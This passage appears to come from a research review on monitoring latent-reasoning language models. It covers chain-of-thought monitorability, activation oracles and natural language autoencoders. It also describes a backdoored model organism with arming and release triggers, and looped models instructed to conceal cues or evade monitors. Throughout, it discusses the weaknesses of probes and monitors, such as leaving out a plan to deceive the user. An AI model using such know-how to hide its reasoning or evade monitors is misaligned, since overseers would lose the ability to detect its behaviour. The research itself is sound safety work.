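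In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether the decoder helps with monitoring. They gave versions of Llama 3.2 1B questions with an added sentence in which the user suggested an answer. A second language model, trained as a monitor, then had to detect when this suggestion had changed the model's answer. The monitor did no better with the decoder's text than with the final answer alone, on either arithmetic or everyday questions. It did do better on arithmetic when it read the output of the plain logit lens.

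They also tried the monitors on arithmetic problems from a different collection. They scored each monitor on how reliably it ranked cases where the hint had changed the answer above cases where it hadn't, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The score was 0.74 with the decoder's text, 0.78 with the answer alone and 0.79 with the logit lens. So a method that forces every thought to represent a step seems to have added nothing useful for detecting when a hint had changed the answer.

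On the everyday questions, the decoder's descriptions all began with "People", whatever the thought. This may be partly because the thoughts contained little to decode, since latent reasoners can often answer such questions without them. A decoder with little information will tend to write the most common opening in its training data. On arithmetic, its descriptions often contained numbers from the right calculation but were noisy and repetitive. Training on worked solutions may also have limited the decoder, because they don't include steps like "use the answer the user suggested".

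### Asking questions about a thought

Some researchers train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about a vector, so that an overseer can ask about a particular concern. For ordinary transformers, they can get training examples from conversations in which they already know the answer. For instance, they might tell an assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, take a vector from its activations, and train the oracle to say what the assistant will talk about.

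Oracles can be unreliable even on ordinary models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Simple changes in the wording of a question moved the oracles' scores by up to 10%. Asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, one oracle confidently invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers point out that a question gives the oracle a cue for making up a plausible answer.

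A project on iter.ca trained an oracle on the continuous thoughts of a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. There was no conversation to supply known answers, so the project used three tasks whose answers a program could check. The oracle had to predict the final answer, predict how removing a thought would affect that answer, and work out the original question from the thoughts and the answer.

The oracle's interpretations were "mostly coherent but wrong". When the developer asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle replied "72", which was the final answer to the problem. All three training tasks involved the final answer, so the oracle had learned to find it but had learned little about the reasoning behind it. These are rough notes on one person's experiments with a small model, and better tasks might produce a better oracle. But someone could easily mistake an oracle's fluency for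 understanding, because even one that can detect only the final answer could give a grammatical reply to a question about the model's motives.

The developer's next idea was to reverse CODI, which trains thoughts to have the same effect on the model as written reasoning. The reversed method would use reinforcement learning to search for ordinary text that leaves the model in the same state as a given thought. Nobody would need to know in advance what the thought means.

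### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built natural language autoencoders on a similar principle. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to restore it, and here the compressed form is text. One model, the verbalizer, receives a vector from inside the model under study and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the vector.

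Anthropic explains that it can't check descriptions directly, because nobody knows what thoughts a vector encodes. It therefore treats a description as good if the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the vector accurately. In each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of a vector, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that give better reconstructions. Each step also uses ordinary training to teach the reconstructor to rebuild the vectors more accurately from the descriptions.

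The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

Guessing the mean vector every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. A verbalizer that has never received an internal vector as input writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first taught it to summarize the text the model had read so far. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

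They built all this for ordinary transformers, and nobody seems to have published a version for a latent reasoner. Ferreira and colleagues mention autoencoders among general methods for interpreting vectors, but for latent reasoners with continuous thoughts they list only the SIM-CoT decoder, a method based on the logit lens, and activation patching.

Looped models seem easier to start with. Each of their vectors belongs to a position in ordinary text, so researchers could train the verbalizer on summaries in the same way. A continuous thought has no new text at its position, so a summary could only repeat the question. The available models are also small and narrow, and a copy of a one-billion-parameter model trained to solve arithmetic problems would probably write poor descriptions. Still, the main training needs no written reasoning, so the method might work on a latent reasoner whose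 developer had not released its training data.

### How to test a translation

Researchers can ask three questions about a proposed translation:

1. Can someone rebuild the vector from the text?
2. Does the text predict the model's behaviour?
3. If someone edits the thought, does the answer change as the translation implies?

Rebuilding the vector from its description is the easiest test for a false translation to pass. For example, the verbalizer might always write "the coach is worried about the weather" for a vector that represents 16 and "the coach is pleased with the weather" for one that represents 20. The reconstructor could learn both associations and rebuild the vectors perfectly from these fluent but false descriptions.

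Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the scores only slightly, which is good evidence that the exact wording didn't carry much hidden information. But the code about the coach would survive all three changes because it depends on the meaning of the sentences. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for straying too far from how the verbalizer first wrote both make such a code less likely. These precautions matter because in some early experiments without the initial training, descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score went up.

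A milder version of the problem remained in the finished autoencoders. One description of a text about Korean historical records falsely said that it referred to a specific chronicle. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Naming the wrong chronicle may help because it still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

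A description can also score well while leaving out what matters most to an overseer, because squared error gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the vectors. If a plan to deceive the user accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out would reduce the score by only about 0.01.

Predicting the model's behaviour is a harder test of the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English question in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model began its reply, and suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples had paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such examples in the data. They also rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and mentions of being tested then tended to become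 less frequent in the descriptions, or at least no more frequent.

Predictions based on a translation are convincing only if they are better than predictions made without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the whole prompt would probably do well on their standard evaluations. A description could therefore appear to reveal the model's thoughts when it mostly repeats information from the prompt. Ferreira and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving one monitor only the final answer, and the SIM-CoT decoder did not improve on that monitor.

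Editing is the most demanding test of a translation because it checks whether the model uses what the translation describes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the translations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with mice, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's original vector. When this edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd sentences.

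Adding the idea of a mouse might simply make the model more likely to write the word "mouse", so another of their experiments is more informative. They asked the model for an odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions to say the model would be penalised for even numbers, without asking for an odd one. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

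The code about the coach would fail an editing test. Changing "worried" to "pleased" might turn a 16 into a 20 and alter the answer to an arithmetic problem, but nothing in either sentence implies that it should. A true translation can also fail the test if the model holds another copy of the information elsewhere, as Liang and Pan found in their small version of CODI, or if the reconstructor is inaccurate.

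The SIM-CoT decoder can't be tested in quite this way because it has no reconstructor to turn edited text back into a vector. But researchers could swap in a thought from another problem, as Cywinski and colleagues did with CODI, and check whether the answer changes to fit the step that the decoder reads from the new thought. This would help show whether the model uses those steps to reach its answer or only encodes them.

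### Are latent thoughts harder to fake?

The developer behind iter.ca argues that a continuous thought is hard to fake because it has no version meant for human readers, and that models probably have less control over how an oracle will interpret their vectors than over what they write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar argument for autoencoders. Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested relies on its honesty, but a verbalizer is trained to describe the vector as fully as possible, so it may report something the model would conceal.

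This seems an advantage when the translator is built after the model and the model never learns from the translator's output. The advantage is weaker for SIM-CoT, which trains the latent reasoner to produce thoughts that a decoder will turn into acceptable text, so that each thought in effect has a version meant for readers. If a developer then rewarded the model for thoughts that decode into harmless sentences, it could learn to produce them whatever it was going to do. Detectors that work directly on the vectors have the same weakness, and Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which models learned to evade them.

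It is also unclear how much we gain by making the model less able to mislead us if the translator can make things up by itself. A misleading chain of thought is at least the model's own output, so researchers can study when and why the model produces it. With a false translation, they first have to work out whether the error came from the model or the translator.

Another objection is that many latent concepts may have no short wording. Human vocabulary developed for the things people need to say to one another, and other distinctions could be more useful to a model that never has to put its thoughts into words. One vector might also hold several ideas, and a decoder that writes a single step would then output only one of them.

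Even a 500-token description can carry only about an eighth as much information as a 4,096-number vector can hold, although a model may not use most of that capacity. The scores of 0.6 to 0.8 are encouraging because they mean short descriptions can capture most of the variation in an ordinary model's vectors. But an ordinary model has to turn its vectors into a word at every position, which may keep them closer to language than continuous thoughts would be.

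Long descriptions would also weaken the argument that latent reasoning leaves less to inspect. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B wrote out its arithmetic and answer in only about 25 tokens. Six continuous thoughts can replace most of that text, but if each needed a 500-token description, an overseer would have 3,000 tokens to read. For arithmetic, a short equation is usually enough. Thoughts about things people can't say concisely would need longer descriptions, but we can learn little about how common such thoughts would be from today's small latent reasoners, because they learned from short written solutions.

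## Training latent reasoners to misbehave and testing monitors on them

Researchers can measure a monitor's false alarms on a harmless model, but to measure how often it misses real misbehaviour, they need a model that misbehaves, and they need to know when it does. For example, if a model is harmlessly doing school arithmetic, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right every time, even if it ignores the model's continuous thoughts.

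A model organism meets both needs. Because researchers plant the fault themselves, they can label each run as faulty or harmless and count how many faulty runs the monitor catches.

Researchers already use model organisms to study written reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed tests for how monitorable a model is, and showed that the tests could detect simple models they had trained to obscure their chains of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) tried to restore monitorability in three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. They rewarded each model for writing chains of thought that were informative about its outputs, and monitorability improved in all three.

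Latent reasoners are harder to label than models that reason in text, because researchers can't read their reasoning to confirm that it is deceptive. A model trained to reason deceptively in continuous thoughts may learn to produce the intended behaviour without the deceptive reasoning.

### A model with two triggers

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tried to get around this by defining the fault through behaviour. The method uses a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Ramjee's model has an arming trigger, which is meant to start immoral reasoning in the continuous thoughts, and a release trigger, which lets that reasoning affect its behaviour. With only the arming trigger, the model should reason immorally but still behave well.

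Ramjee considered arithmetic unsuitable because a deployed model is unlikely to have a reason to hide a calculation. Ramjee instead built the training data from 12,000 short stories about social situations, each with a norm, a moral action and an immoral action. GPT-4o wrote two five-step chains of reasoning for each story. One is about the norm and ends in the moral action. The other is about deception and harmful options but may end in either action, so that a model can learn to make a moral choice after immoral reasoning.

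The model itself was GPT-2 small, trained with Coconut's method of replacing written steps in stages, with two continuous thoughts per step. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor. Ramjee then tested it on 1,000 new stories under each condition:

| Triggers in the prompt | Share of training examples | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
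| None | 40% | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | 20% | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release only | 20% | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | 20% | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The backdoor clearly works. The small differences between the first three rows mean little, because GPT-4o judged the actions and agreed with the known labels only about 92% of the time. Ramjee calls a run "armed" if adding the release trigger would make the model choose the immoral action. Researchers can check this without knowing what any vector means.

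Some of the immoral reasoning may not have been hidden in the test. Ramjee used six thoughts because they gave the clearest difference in behaviour. At two thoughts per step, six replace only three of the five written steps, and the model had been trained to write out the other two. Ramjee doesn't say whether it wrote them in the test. If it did, a monitor might have been able to read some of the reasoning as ordinary text.

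### What Ramjee's probe detected

Ramjee trained a separate probe on each of the six thoughts to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger. The model's actions differed between these two groups. The important test was whether the probes could also distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with no trigger, neither of which was in the training examples. The model's actions look almost the same in these two groups, and guessing would be right half the time.

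| Accuracy of the probe | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 | Thought 5 | Thought 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both triggers or release only | 97.2% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Arming only or no trigger | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

The probe transferred well on the first thought but was close to chance by the sixth. Transfer accuracy was above 88% only in the first row, although Ramjee's discussion says it was above 88% for every thought. In the example runs Ramjee plotted, the armed model's first thoughts were close to those of the model with both triggers, and its later thoughts moved towards those of the harmless runs. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning harm and then suppressing the plan, and recommends that monitors focus on early thoughts.

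A simpler explanation is that the probe only learned to recognise traces of the arming trigger token. That token appears in every case the probe had to flag, in both training and the transfer test, and in none of the others, so such a probe would do well on both. The traces would probably be strongest in the first thought, just after the model has read the prompt, and fade in later thoughts, which matches the pattern in the table.

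Ramjee guarded against a related mistake by including the release trigger in both groups of the training comparison, so the probe can't succeed by detecting it. The actions in the transfer test are nearly identical, so the probe isn't just predicting the action either. Neither precaution rules out that the probe is detecting the arming trigger.

Meeting the behavioural definition doesn't show that a model's thoughts contain immoral reasoning either. When the model is about to write the action, it could look back at the prompt and choose the immoral action if both triggers are there. This shortcut is realistic, since other Coconut models gave the same answers to logic problems when researchers removed their thoughts. But Ramjee's model practised writing out immoral reasoning after the arming trigger in the early stages of training, and some of that reasoning may survive in the vectors, though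 we can't tell from this experiment how much.

Two further experiments would help. First, researchers could train the same fault with two different arming triggers, then train the probe on runs with one trigger and test it on runs with the other. If the probe still worked, it must be detecting something common to both kinds of run. Second, they could use activation patching to insert the thoughts from an armed run into a run that has only the release trigger. If the model then chose the immoral action, the thoughts would be carrying the fault. Both experiments need little compute at this size, and Ramjee has released the code and the stories.

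In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima ran the kind of control that Ramjee's study lacks. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped transformer with only 2.3 million parameters on a task in which the input could leak information about the reward. Probes at every loop scored a perfect 1.0, where guessing scores 0.5. But probes also scored 1.0 on the model before reinforcement learning, and on the input embedding alone, before the model had done any reasoning. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99.

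So the perfect probes could have been detecting the leak in the input rather than any sign that the model was exploiting it. Probes may still be able to read reasoning in loops, but in Fatima's task the leak and the behaviour occurred together so consistently that no probe could have shown it was detecting anything other than the leak. A useful test has to include cases where the cue is present and the model doesn't act on it.

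Even if Ramjee's probe does detect immoral reasoning, 89.4% accuracy would be too low for a monitor used alone. The test had equal numbers of armed and harmless runs, whereas misbehaviour in a deployed model would presumably be rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are armed, and the probe is right 89.4% of the time on both kinds. It would catch about nine armed responses and raise about 1,060 false alarms. The probe could still be useful for choosing which responses to examine more closely.

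Ramjee also acknowledges that a planted fault may differ from one that arises on its own. The training examples taught the model to follow immoral reasoning with moral actions, so it isn't surprising if signs of immorality fade from its later thoughts. A model that became deceptive without such training might not show this pattern, and a monitor that read only its early thoughts could miss the deception.

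### Written and latent reasoning at matched rates

Ferreira and colleagues avoided the problem with the trigger by including the hint (the user's suggested answer) in every case their monitors judged.

To label each case, they ran the model with and without the hint. One problem asks how many days John will take to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, and the answer is 60. Suppose the hint is the user suggesting 60. If the model answers 40 without the hint and 60 with it, it relied on the hint. If it answers 60 both times, it counts as not having relied on it. The monitor sees only the run with the hint.

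The hints were always correct, so a monitor had to distinguish a model that solved the problem from one that copied the answer. If the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have detected copying fairly reliably from the answer alone, because a model would rarely reach the same wrong answer by itself.

The study compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B: one that answers directly, one that writes out its reasoning, and two latent reasoners trained with CODI and SIM-CoT. At first, these models responded to hints very differently. A correct hint raised the direct model's accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 25.5% to 47.5% but lowered CODI's from 55.5% to 30.7%. Comparing monitors on these models would have confused the effect of latent reasoning with that of how often each model used hints.

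Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four models to use hints, and saved versions of each as its reliance on them increased. By the end, every model answered more than 93% of the arithmetic problems correctly when it had the hint, while accuracy without the hint had hardly changed. The team could then compare monitors across models that relied on hints at similar rates.

On arithmetic, monitors that read the models' ordinary output did best when that output included written reasoning, because the written steps often contradicted the answer. For example, the steps might end at 40 while the answer given was 60. When the model had relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last written step 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it hadn't.

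On everyday questions, written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage. A model can easily write a plausible case for whatever answer the user suggested, and the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of the cases where the model had relied on the hint (and 7% of the others). To check that the monitor was relying on contradictions, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from random other questions, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Chain-of-thought monitoring worked here mainly because the models were bad at hiding their reliance on the hint.

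On arithmetic, a monitor that read the latent reasoners' logit lens output did about as well as one that read written reasoning. A probe on the internal vectors at the answer was the best monitor for most models and tasks, and it worked well for both latent and written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is latent.

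The probe's success is encouraging for anyone who expects to lose readable reasoning, but it is little evidence that we can read latent thoughts. The probe worked just as well on the model that answers directly, which has no intermediate thoughts to read, and its decisions tended to depend on the vectors for the answer. It seems to recognise an answer that came from the prompt. For latent reasoners on arithmetic, a second set of probes that could use only the reasoning mostly did better than monitors reading the logit lens, so the thoughts do contain some of the signal. On everyday questions, monitors restricted to the reasoning generally did worse.

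The conclusion also depends on testing the probes on the kind of data they were trained on. Ferreira and colleagues then tried them on questions from different collections, with the following scores (the change from familiar data is in brackets):

| Model | Probe on new arithmetic problems | Probe on new everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
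| CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

The probes' performance changed little on arithmetic. On everyday questions, it fell far more for the two latent reasoners' probes than for the others, and the SIM-CoT probe was barely better than guessing. So the type of reasoning mattered when the questions were unfamiliar, as they would be for a monitor in real use. It isn't clear why, since latent reasoners can often answer such questions without their latent thoughts.

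Relying on a user's correct suggestion is also a mild fault, and the researchers had thousands of labelled examples of it to train their probes on. Overseers looking for a fault they don't yet know about would have no such examples.

### How to score a chain of thought that may hide a cue

Looped transformers still write out a chain of thought, but the loops might make that text harder to monitor, as some people suspected in Astra's case. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed the number of loops in Ouro and kept everything else about the model the same.

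The model received a cue, and a monitor judged whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged the cue and used it to reach the answer. In five tasks (logic, science, engineering, health, and safety), the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (law, knowledge, and preference), it was an extra condition for the model to take into account.

Counting how often the monitor flags the cue isn't enough, because the model would have answered some questions correctly without it. Wang and colleagues estimate the smallest share of successes that the cue must have caused:

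minimum share = (success rate with cue − success rate without cue) / success rate with cue

monitorability score = share of successes the monitor flags / minimum share, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts without the cue and 80 of 100 with it. The cue must account for at least 30 of the 80 successes, or 37.5%. If the monitor flags 24 of the 80, which is 30%, the score is 0.30 / 0.375 = 0.8. If it flags 30 or more, the score is 1.

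The score has no penalty for false alarms. A monitor that flagged all 80 successes would also score 1, and the score doesn't depend on whether the flagged successes are the ones the cue caused. This matters less for Wang and colleagues because they compare scores between loop settings and use the same monitor throughout, the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They also tried two OpenAI models as monitors on the logic task, and all three gave the same verdict in more than 90% of cases.

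They calculated a score for each question from four attempts, then averaged the scores. With so few attempts, one changed verdict can shift a question's score substantially. They kept only the questions on which the cue improved success at all three loop settings. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer questions, and the logic task started with only 50.

### From four loops to eight

Wang and colleagues ran Ouro with its usual four loops and then with six and eight. They tested it under ordinary conditions, with an instruction to conceal the cue, and with an instruction to evade a monitor that was looking for it. These are the scores, in per cent, when they told the model to conceal the cue and the monitor read only the chain of thought:

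| Task | Ouro-1.4B, 4 loops | Ouro-1.4B, 8 loops | Ouro-2.6B, 4 loops | Ouro-2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Law | 93.2 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Preference | 99.1 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 97.2 |

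The smaller model's score nearly halved on logic and fell substantially on science and engineering. The larger model's scores on these tasks fell less. They rose slightly from four loops to six, then dropped at eight. The instruction to evade a monitor had similar effects. For example, the larger model's logic score fell from 74.6% to 54.8%.

Wang and colleagues describe the other five tasks as relatively stable, which is fair for most of them. But the smaller model's health score rose by 20 points, so extra loops sometimes made the cue easier to spot. The safety scores were already so low at four loops that they had little room to fall.

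On science questions, at least, extra loops seem to reduce what the model discloses even when it hasn't been told to hide the cue, although the paper presents the decline as happening when it has. Without that instruction, the smaller model's science score fell from 49.5% to 32.8%, about as much as it did with the instruction, and the larger model's fell from 66.2% to 50.0%. The smaller model's logic and engineering scores also fell, but the larger model's did not fall much.

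Wang and colleagues checked two simple explanations: extra loops might have made the model worse at the tasks, or might have shortened its chains of thought and left the monitor less to read. Average success rates and chain lengths stayed about the same or rose slightly. Across 32 comparisons between four and eight loops, the change in monitorability was not significantly correlated with the change in success rate (−0.13) or the change in length (0.25). A sample this small could miss a moderate correlation.

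At eight loops, the smaller model still relied on the cue for most of its correct answers to logic problems, so a reduced need for the cue is unlikely to explain why it disclosed this reliance much less often than at four loops. At four loops, it solved 8.5% of the problems without the cue and 54% when it had the cue and was told to conceal it, so the cue accounted for at least 84% of its successes. At eight loops, the rates were 13% and 49%, and the cue accounted for at least 73%.

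Wang and colleagues illustrate the change with a puzzle about matching students to philosophy chapters. At four loops, the model openly worked towards the user's guess and reasoned about how to reach it without appearing to depend on it. At six, it mentioned the guess as a check on its own reasoning. At eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. The researchers found similar examples in science and engineering, but say their experiments don't establish why extra loops have this effect.

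The final answer sometimes included what the chain of thought left out. When the monitor could read both, the smaller model's logic score at eight loops was 59.7%, compared with 41.8% from the chain of thought alone. That was still lower than its score of 77.9% at four loops.

At six or eight loops, Ouro runs deeper than it did for most of its training. The experiment is therefore a good test of what could happen if a company deepened a finished model by changing a setting. It is a weaker guide to models trained from the start with eight loops, which might learn to write differently. The extra loops might also disturb Ouro in ways that don't affect its success rate.

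### Looped models against ordinary ones

Wang and colleagues also compared the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models. Two roughly matched it in number of parameters, two in number of layers, and two in the total number of layers it passes through over its two loops. With an instruction to conceal the cue, Nanbeige averaged 78.8% over the eight tasks, and the ordinary models averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. Under ordinary conditions, Nanbeige scored 81.4%, higher than all six.

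So there is no sign that looping by itself makes a model less monitorable. But the comparison could easily miss a modest effect, because the models differ in their training data, later training and general ability. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B are both ordinary models of roughly Nanbeige's size, yet their averages under the concealment instruction were more than ten points apart. Nobody could tell from these figures whether looping had lowered Nanbeige's score by five points. Nanbeige also loops only twice, which makes it much shallower than Ouro, whose scores fell only when it ran more than its usual four loops.

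A better comparison would control how each model was trained. Wang and colleagues cite two studies that they say have begun to examine looped models through post-training. In *LoopRPT* (2026), Tang, Jiang and colleagues adapt reinforcement learning to looped models. Ordinary training maximizes the probability of the correct next token. Their approach builds on a method that instead rewards the model when its output matches how the text really continues, so the model learns to reason about what comes next. They aim to improve the latent reasoning that looped models need for difficult tokens.

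*LoopRPT* is about training looped models rather than monitoring them, but methods like it could change how much these models write down. Jeffrey G. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, so a looped model that seems easy to monitor before this kind of training would need testing again afterwards.

The other study is a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn, Alek Westover and a co-author. According to its title, deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones "in a setting". This doesn't contradict the Nanbeige result, since Nanbeige has only two loops and is hardly deep, and the title limits the claim to one setting.

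Wang and colleagues told Ouro to hide the cue but didn't train it to. A model following an instruction may hide things clumsily, as Ouro did at four loops when it wrote about the guess it was supposed to conceal. Training a looped model and an ordinary one to hide the same fault would be a harder test for monitors. If both started from the same data, researchers could also be more confident that the loops caused any difference in detection. They could then try Bakker and Anwar's repair on whichever model had become harder to monitor, since a looped model still writes text that a developer can reward. Coconut and CODI have no written reasoning to reward, so they would need a different repair.

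## Whether results from small models hold for frontier systems

Most attempts to read latent reasoners have used models with at most a few billion parameters, solving school problems. Frontier models are far larger. They also learn more from rewards for correct outcomes, do open-ended work, may have a different design, and could have reasons to hide what they are doing. Each of these differences could prevent findings from small models from applying to frontier models.

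### Vectors that learned from written steps

Coconut and CODI learn from written reasoning, which may be why the logit lens works on them. Liang and Pan's experiments suggested this for CODI. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can rebuild written steps from continuous thoughts with high fidelity, as we would expect if the thoughts were compressed text. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their encouraging results may be an artifact of this training. They warn that the logit lens may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning during pre-training.

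Ordinary reasoning models give some idea of what happens when training stops rewarding readable steps. A reward for the correct final answer doesn't depend on how the model words its reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) measures drift as the average KL divergence between human writing and the model's, and proves that a model can drift without limit while its reward never falls. Training on a fixed set of written examples limits the drift, because the model has to keep matching them.

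This shows what outcome rewards allow, which may differ from what they usually cause. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that monitorable reasoning may therefore reduce performance. The proof supports this less than it seems to, because a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the most likely answer, and their definition counts that as drift even if the written reasoning stays the same. They reply that if a model reaches the right answer after reasoning that would lead a person to a wrong one, its words must have changed meaning, but the model might instead have ignored what it wrote.

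Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small base models on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, once with written solutions and once with outcome rewards. Three other models then read part of each chain of thought, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer it would reach.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after outcome rewards | Legibility compared with supervised training |
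|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

A negative number in the last column means readers found the outcome-trained text harder to follow. Qwen was the only model that showed no loss, and the only one that could already solve most of the problems. (The accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models kept writing after they had answered.) Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from having to learn something new. Three models are too few to be sure, but if the conclusion is right, drift will be worst on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

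The drift in these small models was mild. Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025), as summarised by Sullivan and Koller, reports that frontier models have drifted further. Jose found illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them considerably reduced performance. This suggests that the models were using words that people couldn't follow, though removing text might also harm a model just by putting it in an unfamiliar state. These models were still limited to a human vocabulary, a constraint that doesn't apply to continuous thoughts.

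However, starting from a model of human text may keep latent thoughts readable for a while without any further pressure. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026; not the Cui who studied Huginn) classes Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised because their training objectives hardly constrain the thoughts. The thoughts could have drifted away from words, but on arithmetic they mostly didn't.

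### What reinforcement learning has done to continuous thoughts

Researchers have only recently managed to train continuous thoughts with outcome rewards. Reinforcement learning normally makes the steps behind a correct answer more probable, but a model doesn't pick a continuous thought from a list, so the thought has no probability to raise. The method in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes each thought four times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so the results differ slightly. It then fits a bell curve to those results and uses the curve's height at the actual thought in place of a probability. After a correct answer, training moves the centre of the curve towards that thought.

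They applied this to Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. The chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose in all 12 combinations of model and test, by up to 12 points. Accuracy on a single attempt rose much less. For CODI on Llama, it went from 55.22% to 55.27% on GSM8K.

Consecutive thoughts differed more in direction than before, while each sequence of thoughts spanned fewer independent directions. You et al. interpret this as a clearer progression from one stage of thinking to the next. But we can't tell from these changes whether people could still read the thoughts, which might have become cleaner representations of numbers or moved away from words altogether.

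Two other projects come close to answering this. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a latent reasoner whose thoughts still decoded into steps after reinforcement learning, and those steps became more consistent. Its reward included a term for coherence between decoded steps, so the result shows that developers can reward readability but doesn't show that readability survives without such a reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, examined an eight-billion-parameter latent reasoner called SWITCH before and after reinforcement learning. They describe their method as passing corrections through the latent computation, but explain under limitations that the earlier supervised training did the most to shape the thoughts.

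The need for stable training may also keep latent thoughts close to vectors the model already handles well. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on latent reasoning is unstable, partly because exploration moves the vectors outside the region where the model works properly. Its remedies include ignoring invalid attempts and restricting exploration noise. If every successful training method has to do something similar, latent thoughts may not be able to drift as freely as text can. But a vector can still change its meaning while staying within that region.

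The experiment that would settle this needs fairly little compute. You et al. trained on four graphics cards, so a small team could repeat that training and run the logit lens and activation patching on the same model before and after it. The team should also continue training on problems that the starting model can't solve, because that is where Sullivan and Koller saw drift in text.

### Tasks without an answer key

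When a model does school arithmetic, researchers know which numbers to look for in its latent thoughts, but they don't know what to look for when it is negotiating a contract or planning a cyberattack. Two studies have tested larger latent reasoners on harder tasks, but in both it is doubtful that the thoughts contained much worth interpreting.

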